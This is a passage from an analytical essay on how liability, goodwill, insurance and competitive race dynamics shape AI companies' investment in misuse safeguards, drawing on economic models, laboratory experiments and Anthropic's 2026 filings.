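A company also loses money when it refuses customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that declines to make some types of facial recognition software for fear of harming civil liberties. Microsoft had warned that governments and businesses could use this technology to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech, and it asked for regulation that would make companies invest in preventing such uses. Askell and colleagues explain that a company that isn't liable for misuse may sincerely want a system nobody can misuse and still find that the safeguards cost more than they bring in.

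Refusing one use can cost a company much more than that sale. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing.

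Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the amended filing of 2 November. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

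At this scale, even short delays are expensive. Anthropic's revenue is about $185 million a day, so if a new model would raise it by a tenth, waiting three weeks for a better filter would cost about $390 million. Running the classifiers now costs less. Even if all of Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter had been for computing, a 1% surcharge for classifiers would have been $175 million. At the early 2025 rate of 23.7%, it would have been more than $4 billion.

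Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep sales growing, which makes safeguards that slow sales harder to defend internally.

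However, Anthropic is not short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have done this because a business trying to sell shares has a reason to sound profitable.

### A model of one company

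A small economic model can show how these pressures combine with goodwill. Let *q* be the level of a company's safeguards, from 0 (none) to 1 (all misuse prevented). The safeguards cost *kq*²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The constant *k* reflects the expense of prevention, including computing, lost sales and delays. Without safeguards, misuse would do harm *H* to outsiders, and safeguards reduce this to *H*(1 − *q*).

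The company itself ends up paying a share ℓ of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost business. Other people bear the rest, and the company gives their losses a weight θ, which stands for its goodwill. At θ = 0 it ignores them, and at θ = 1 it minds a stranger's loss as much as its own. The company chooses *q* to make the following total as small as possible:

*kq*²/2 + (ℓ + θ(1 − ℓ))*H*(1 − *q*)

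A slight increase in *q* adds to the cost of safeguards at the rate *kq*, and reduces the harm that the company cares about at the rate (ℓ + θ(1 − ℓ))*H*. The company keeps improving its safeguards until these two are equal, or until it has prevented everything:

q* = min(1, (ℓ + θ(1 − ℓ))H/k)

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is $10 billion a year, *k* is $20 billion a year, and the company pays a tenth of the harm, so ℓ = 0.1.

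| Goodwill (θ) | Safeguard level | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 9.50 | 9.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.34 | 8.15 | 8.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

A company that cares only about profit does something to prevent misuse, but very little. At θ = 1, the company chooses a safeguard level of 0.5, which is best for society as a whole. Safeguards beyond that level would cost more than the harm they prevented.

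The first increase in goodwill prevents the most harm per dollar. When θ rises from 0 to 0.3, the company spends about $320 million more on safeguards but saves $135 million in damages, so it gives up about $180 million. This prevents $1.35 billion of harm, or more than $7 for each dollar given up. Raising θ from 0.3 to 1 prevents less than $2 of harm per dollar, because the company has already made the cheap improvements. Modest goodwill can therefore do some good, as long as the company is still willing to give up the $180 million.

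Goodwill and liability are substitutes in this model. A company with no goodwill would also choose a safeguard level of 0.185 if it had to pay for 37% of the harm. Raising goodwill (θ) from 0 to 0.3 raises the safeguard level by 0.135 when the company must pay for 10% of the harm (ℓ = 0.1), but by only 0.03 when it must pay for 80% (ℓ = 0.8). It makes no difference when the company must already pay for all of it (ℓ = 1). Goodwill therefore matters most where the law is weak, which is roughly the situation of AI developers today.

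Cheaper safeguards reduce the need for both. If *k* falls from 20 to 5, the company with no goodwill chooses a level of 0.2, slightly more than the company with θ = 0.3 chose when *k* was 20. Research that makes classifiers cheaper can therefore have as much effect as an increase in goodwill, and it works even on companies whose goodwill hasn't increased.

The model does not account for ignorance. Askell and colleagues warn that a company overconfident about its system will invest too little in reducing the risk. If the company with θ = 1 believes *H* is 2 when it is 10, it chooses a level of 0.1, and the public would be safer with a half-hearted company that knew the true value.

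The model also treats goodwill as fixed, but the way people talk about a company may change it. Askell and colleagues assumed for most of their analysis that companies seek only profit, though they did not believe this and cautioned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Engineers who hear every day that the lawyers have accounted for the risk may stop thinking of it as their own problem. Corporate law permits a θ above zero, though it doesn't specify how large. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects.

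### Why catastrophic harm is the hard case

One remedy is to raise ℓ, which could work for ordinary fraud. If the law made companies pay for all the harm their models contributed to, even a company with no goodwill would choose the right level of safeguards. But this fails when the damages exceed everything the company owns.

Suppose the harm in the example comes from a single possible attack, with a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, as before. The law makes the company liable for all of the damage, but the company has only $100 billion. It goes bankrupt after the attack, and the victims collect a tenth of what it owes them. For the company, ℓ is therefore still 0.1 despite its full legal liability, and it chooses a safeguard level of 0.05.

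If the attack would instead do $10 trillion of damage, society should want complete prevention in this model. But the company still can't lose more than $100 billion, so it still chooses 0.05. Once the damage exceeds what the company can lose, a worse disaster doesn't make it any more careful. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Askell and colleagues also noted in a footnote that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if its ability to pay caps what a catastrophe would cost it.

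Goodwill has no such cap, because someone who cares about strangers cares more when more of them are in danger. In the $10 trillion case, a company with θ = 0.3 would choose complete prevention, as would one with θ = 0.2. This is the best economic argument for wanting well-meaning people in charge of dangerous models. But it assumes that their concern grows in proportion to the harm and that they take a 1% chance seriously. Trout observes that managers usually hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Even managers who care deeply about preventing a pandemic may give priority to an upcoming product launch.

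How much a company has to lose also matters. Trout tested AI companies' finances in mid-2025 against a judgment of $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid. Many startups would probably have gone bankrupt, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived only if investors had been willing to put in more money. But by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than seven times the $20 billion judgment.

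Anthropic could still fail if the loss were larger. Its liquidity would cover less than 15% of a trillion-dollar loss, and it needs much of that money for its spending commitments. Mills reports that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other contracts and endanger the company's access to computing. A large judgment might therefore ruin Anthropic before it ran out of cash.

That prospect might also make it more careful. The owners of a ruined company lose its future profits as well as its present assets, and AI companies expect their future profits to be enormous. Trout argues that simple models of bankruptcy leave this out, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout thinks other distortions matter more, including the race for market share. But although expected future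 profits raise the amount shareholders can lose, they still can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the harm to the public can exceed that.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. Anthropic did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the law requires a company to tell investors what they might lose, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be investors.

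### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a company responsible for harm however careful it was, whereas the usual rule of negligence requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it hurts, even after taking precautions. He reports that support for strict liability grew considerably in 2026, as AI agents caused a series of incidents and developers' own warnings became more urgent. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, predicted a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models.

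Strict liability is attractive because victims would no longer have to establish what a developer knew and which tests it skipped, when the developer holds most of the evidence. It also suits a technology for which nobody has settled what reasonable care means. In the model, strict liability raises ℓ.

The first of three drawbacks Kahn lists is that strict liability might not work, and there is good reason to think so for misuse. Victims would still have to show that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is difficult if the attacker used several models or was never caught. A developer could also go bankrupt before paying all the damages, so strict liability deters least when the harm is greatest. It is likely to work better against frequent frauds and break-ins than against a pandemic.

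Holding developers liable for misuse could also curtail open-source AI. A company that has published its model's weights can't ban users or add filters, but it would remain responsible for whatever strangers did with the model for years afterwards. Many companies would stop publishing weights. People who mainly fear catastrophic misuse might welcome that, but a rule that covered every model would also deprive small laboratories and hospitals of models that pose little danger.

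Strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm done through a law firm's or bank's software may prefer to build that software itself, so that it can control how people use the model. This might reduce misuse, but it would give a few AI companies control of more of the economy.

### Insurance

Insurance spreads a loss that would ruin one company across many companies and years. It could also prevent harm if insurers act as private regulators. An insurer can inspect a developer's safeguards, set conditions, charge more for weak security or refuse to cover a reckless company. Premiums turn the risk of a remote disaster into a yearly expense, which even a manager who plans to leave in three years can't ignore.

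Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium is the same whether or not the company installs a filter, the company gains nothing by installing it, and ℓ falls towards zero for any loss the policy covers. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, but concedes that insurers have sometimes made things worse by charging too little to win customers, encouraging box-ticking, or helping clients hide information that might be used against them in court.

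Existing insurance covers little of the catastrophic risk. Trout writes that policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A foreign government's attack on a power grid could fall under two of these exclusions. Even without exclusions, commercial insurers seem willing to cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 2% of a trillion-dollar loss. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic told its investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", and Nolan reports its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity.

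Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. Trout would forbid developers from using an insurer that a single company owns, because a company that insures itself this way still bears its own losses. The insurance would cover far less than the worst-case losses, but the inspections might still help, since safeguards that prevent a $20 billion attack may also prevent a larger one.

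Critics doubt that anyone can set a price for a disaster that has never happened. Trout replies with studies of how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Another objection is that politicians might treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate AI directly. If the members of a mutual insurer all want low premiums, they may also be tempted to believe that they are all safe.

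For losses too large for any private insurer, Trout has suggested that the government provide the cover and charge developers according to their risk. This would avoid the problem of bankruptcy, because the company would pay before the disaster. In the earlier example, a company that could never pay $1 trillion in damages would owe a premium of $10 billion a year. Raising its safeguard level to 0.5 would cut the premium to $5 billion, which would be worthwhile even for a company with no goodwill. But the premium depends on the government's estimate of the annual risk, which is 1% in the example. If the government underestimates it at 0.1%, the premium starts at $1 billion and the company goes back to a safeguard level of 0.05. If the government overestimates it at 10%, the premium starts at $100 billion, which is more than Anthropic earns in a year.

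## What does competition do to a developer that cares about safety?

A company choosing safeguards can weigh their cost against the harm it wants to prevent. If it has rivals, it must also consider how they will respond, so it can care a good deal about safety and still conclude that adding safeguards would only hand the market to a less careful company. Economists have modelled when this reasoning holds, and experimenters have observed how people behave in similar situations.

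### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

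In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what they call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety slightly below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

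*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

A leader that takes more care than Δ/*e* will lose the race, so the most safety it can afford is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team's best choice depends on the leader's safety level. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting it win, or almost 0.4 from cutting its own safety to just under 0.4 and overtaking, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth about 0.2, and the second team would gain nothing by overtaking.

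| Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford with a lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

A closer race is more dangerous. With a lead of 0.05, the risk is 90% when enmity (*e*) is 0.5, and it reaches zero only if enmity falls to 0.05. Companies therefore need far more goodwill to stay safe when they are closely matched than when one has a clear lead.

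Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when chance determines how capable each team is. The next table applies them to teams whose capabilities vary over a range as wide as the range of safety levels.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
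| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 67% to 42%, but adding three more teams raises it back to 67%. This knowledge also increases the risk, because teams that know they are nearly tied have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

### What enmity measures

Enmity is what a company loses if a rival succeeds safely in its place, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster instead of its own safe success. A company can therefore have low enmity because it cares little about winning or because it cares a lot about the victims of a disaster.

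Suppose that winning is worth $10 billion to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth $5 billion because the company keeps some of its business, and a disaster is worth nothing. Losing to the rival is $5 billion worse than winning, and a disaster is $10 billion worse, so the company's enmity is 5/10, or 0.5. Suppose its managers also care about the public, and count the harm a disaster would do to other people as a further loss of $10 billion. A disaster is then $20 billion worse than winning, so the company's enmity falls to 5/20, or 0.25. If both companies care this much and the lead is 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

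Askell and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, which suggests close to zero enmity toward such a project.

Contracts can reduce enmity too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. If every company pledges half and values the donations as much as its own profits, effective enmity falls by half, such as from 0.5 to 0.25. The pledge achieves less if the companies care less about the causes. When they regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls only to 0.31, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk is 36%.

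Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. Even a leader that doesn't mind who wins must therefore cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead if its lead is 0.2 and its rival has an enmity of 1. The leader's good intentions may even keep it in the race. It can win with slightly more safety than its rival, whatever level the rival chooses, so it can justify each small cut as better for the public than letting the rival win, until its safety reaches 0.2. If the leader had instead kept its safety at 1 and convinced the rival that it would not respond, the rival could have won with a safety level of almost 0.8. In this model, a well-meaning leader that races to keep a worse company from winning can produce a much worse outcome than one that lets the other company win.

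### Applying the model to misuse

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about powerful AI that its builders fail to control. Their model does not include criminals, and extending it to misuse changes the result in several ways.

In the model, a disaster ruins the winner along with everyone else, so even a selfish leader takes as much care as the race allows. But misuse mostly hurts outsiders, and the company whose AI helped the attacker may keep most of its profits. Δ/*e* is then only an upper limit on how much care the leader takes, and a company with neither goodwill nor liability has little reason to reach it.

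The model also counts only the winner's safety, whereas an attacker can use the second-best model, or the fifth.

The extension gives a more encouraging result for safeguards that slow progress only slightly. A score of *c* − *s* implies that complete safety reduces progress by one full unit. If it reduces progress by only *k* units, the second team has to cut its safety by Δ/*k* to overtake, and the leader can maintain a safety level of min(1, Δ/(*ke*)). With *k* = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety even at the highest enmity. Competition should therefore rarely force a company to drop classifiers that slow progress as little as Anthropic's do. Delaying a release by months or withholding a model slows progress much more, so competition threatens those measures first.

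### When companies can slow down together

The teams in this model choose once, but real companies watch each other for years and can change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that seek only profit would slow development without a government forcing them. The paper was published shortly after several heads of AI companies had backed calls for a slowdown.

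Each company can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. The safety level, which is the level of AI capability society can handle safely, rises at a constant speed *g* that is slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only when at least one company's capability exceeds the safety level, and the risk rises or stays the same as that company gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β.

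Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, two companies that are level and at the safety limit advance only as fast as safety does. If one of them falls behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader may wait for it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither company would gain by departing from it alone. The result depends on λ, a measure of the risk that racing brings:

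| Risk from racing (λ) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing |

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both companies value faster growth more than the safety they give up, so they would rather both race than both pace. The public might prefer that both pace, but the companies don't count its losses. Above 1, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

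Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with λ = 0.9, if the companies start level, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing 0.34, in multiples of what a company currently earns in one unit of time. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. A company that starts slightly ahead and waits for a rival that never slows gets 0.3396, a little less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Two pairs of companies with the same technology and motives could therefore behave differently, with one pair pacing and the other racing.

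Two companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to go to full speed permanently once the other stops holding back. This is easier when the companies are patient, because the greatest dangers of a race come late. Faster progress in safety also helps, because it lowers both limits. If λ stayed at 0.9 while *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A leader already far above the safety level may refuse to wait at all, because it would give up a great deal of growth and remain in danger throughout the pause.

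Neither company has any goodwill in this model. Fudenberg and Koh note in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted some of society's losses, and a small extension of their model suggests how much easier. At the lower limit, the extra growth from racing is worth exactly as much as the future profits it puts at risk. If each company also gave the public's loss as much weight as the loss of all its own future profits, it would have twice as much to lose, so the lower limit would halve, from 0.5 to 0.25. At a risk of 0.3 or 0.4, companies that care only about profit would race, but companies with this much goodwill could pace. They might still race if they didn't trust each other.

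#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a model and deploying it, and rivals see the model only once it is deployed. A company that secretly develops at full speed can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead after its rival notices. In the example above, if the risk stays at 0.9 whenever capability exceeds the safety level, pacing breaks down once the lag is longer than about 0.6 units of time. If the risk is high enough, pacing holds however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal progress.

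This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its safety. Companies in the newer model can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. AI companies release new models every few months, so the newer model is probably the better guide, except perhaps near the end of a race that one company expects to win for good.

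### One careful company among three

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of losing control of AI. Its inputs are illustrative. When the laboratories race, each spends half its computing power on making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three kept to the limit that is best for them jointly, the chance would be 6%.

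If only one laboratory kept to that limit, the other two would slow down from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. The careful laboratory would achieve about 27% of what the common limit would. The effect is modest, but it contradicts the claim that one company's restraint is useless because its rivals will do whatever it doesn't.

Gan also separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of indifference to others. In the race, each laboratory takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% if each laboratory counted all of the danger but still competed for the prize, and to 12% if each remained indifferent but speed no longer helped it win. Concern for others therefore more than halves the risk even during the race, though ending the race would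 reduce it further. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, concern has the larger effect. Laboratories that count all the danger then spend 3.1% of their computing on capability research, compared with 5.2% for indifferent laboratories that have no prize to race for. The concern in this model extends only to the other laboratories, and developers who also cared about the public would presumably slow down more.

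### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues describe what makes a company more likely to hold back when it is unsure about its rivals. By cooperation they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, while companies go on competing in everything else. Let *p* be the chance, in a company's own estimation, that its rival will cooperate. Four outcomes are possible. Both cooperate (worth *a* to the company), it cooperates alone (*b*), it takes advantage of a cooperative rival (*c*), or neither cooperates (*d*). It should cooperate if

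*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five conditions makes this inequality easier to satisfy:

- high trust: the company thinks its rival is likely to cooperate (*p* is high);
- shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high);
- low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (*b* is high);
- low advantage: taking advantage of a careful rival brings little (*c* is low);
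- shared downside: both suffer if neither cooperates (*d* is low).

Suppose that *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1. Cooperation is then worth 4*p* and defection 4*p* + 1, so the company does better by defecting however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose that the company's managers would be ashamed to profit from a rival's restraint, which lowers *c* to 3. The company then cooperates if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If something also reduces the loss from cooperating alone, so that *b* rises to 0.5, the company cooperates if it thinks that likelihood is more than a third.

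Goodwill in this example makes cooperation possible, but only if the companies trust each other. With *b* still at 0, a well-meaning company that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of cooperating will cut its safety spending, just as a selfish company would. An observer therefore can't infer from the cut that the company lacks goodwill. It may only be pessimistic about its rival, and the rival may be well-meaning and pessimistic too.

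Askell and colleagues warn that treating competition as a single choice like this one makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating. Trust can also break down, because when one company visibly loses trust in another, the other has a reason to trust it less.

### A race in the laboratory

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and in which developers copy whoever is doing better. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between those two levels, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves everyone worse off than if all had developed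 safely.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar race into a game and analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

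The payoffs gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the race, and the opponent earns less than 9 units. The winning player can expect about 99 units even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk.

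From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time both when it was 60% and when it was 90%. The data supported none of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants who liked gambling in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

The main findings come from a search for other patterns after these hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

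The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round when both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again.

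The experiment suggests that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the size of the risk they are taking. If managers behave the same way, one reckless company could make others less careful, and a visibly careful one could make them more careful. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. It also doesn't test goodwill, because an Unsafe choice put nobody else in danger of a setback.

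### Markets and morals

Other experiments do involve harm to a third party. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse be killed. The mice were young and healthy, but the laboratory no longer needed them. Participants who decided alone saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of these 124 people accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less.

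Other participants took part in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died. According to a passage from the study on the web page *Markets Tempt*, 22.2% of traders never made a deal when one buyer faced one seller, and 24.1% never did in a larger market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

The same passage complicates this conclusion, because 27.1% of the people who decided alone refused even €50. About a quarter of participants therefore refused under every condition, and the market seems mainly to have changed the decisions of people who would otherwise have accepted only some amount above €10. A company's behaviour in a race may similarly depend on whether its leaders would never give up a safeguard or would merely prefer to keep it.

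Unlike people deciding alone, traders in the market also had more than one opportunity to make a deal, and it took two of them to kill the mouse, so each could put some of the blame on the other. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. They also objected that the buyer and seller had identical roles, so the two-person market was just bargaining over a sum of money.

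Competition also gives developers the excuse that someone else will act if they don't. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people use this excuse by letting some participants take a selfish action that another participant could take if they declined. Having the excuse made people act more selfishly, but only when there was no general agreement that the action was wrong.

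Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer that did so could hardly excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. That excuse is likely to be more tempting where there is no such agreement, such as on whether to publish a powerful model's weights or release a model after three weeks of testing instead of six. This could explain why Grok's defences are strong on biology and weak elsewhere, though fear of the consequences would explain it too.

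The largest test so far suggests that competition makes people behave slightly less morally on average. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design their own experiments on the question, and randomly assigned about 18,000 online participants to 45 of the designs. The average effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a striking result from one design, such as the mouse experiment, is weak evidence about competition in general.

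### From participants to companies

Experimenters can assign people to conditions at random, so if one group behaves worse than another, the difference in conditions is probably the reason. Nobody can do this with AI companies. A careful company and a careless one also differ in their founders, customers and finances, so comparing them can't show whether their conditions caused the difference in behavior.

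But the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a company. The prize in the race game was £2, while a leading AI company may gain or lose billions. People who would give up €10 for a principle may still abandon it to save their business. Participants also knew from a video exactly what would happen to the mouse. Someone who approves a model's release knows only that it might help an unidentified attacker, and such a remote possibility is easier to ignore.

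Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. When engineers, lawyers and executives all take part in a release, each may feel only partly responsible, like the two traders who agreed on a mouse's death. But a company can adopt a rule before the pressure starts and give someone the authority to enforce it. Participants in these experiments played anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect, and they had no colleagues to remind them of their promises.

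The people who run AI companies are not a random sample. Some founded or joined their companies because they worried about the dangers of AI, which may make them more careful than the average participant in an experiment. But they also chose to enter a highly competitive industry, and those who disliked racing may have left it. Experiments with students and online volunteers can't show which of these tendencies is stronger.

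## Have AI companies kept their safety promises under commercial pressure?

Since 2023, AI companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models, guard them and, if necessary, stop building them. Companies made many of these promises when they were easy to keep. Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did once keeping the promise became harder. This comparison is the nearest thing to an experiment on real companies, but it is a rough one, because companies choose their own promises and can keep easy ones without having good intentions.

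### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Several of the commitments concern misuse. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws.

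*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own material, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

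The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, so they don't show that the companies broke half their promises. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero, even though it may have good security reasons for secrecy. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could earn a point for describing a programme that its staff neglect.

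Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed a company's behavior, since the company may have promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to help show whether it made a difference. The scores fit concern for reputation at least as well as they fit goodwill. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and journalists and governments watch these companies closely. Legal pressure is a poor explanation, because the commitments carried no penalties and nobody monitored them.

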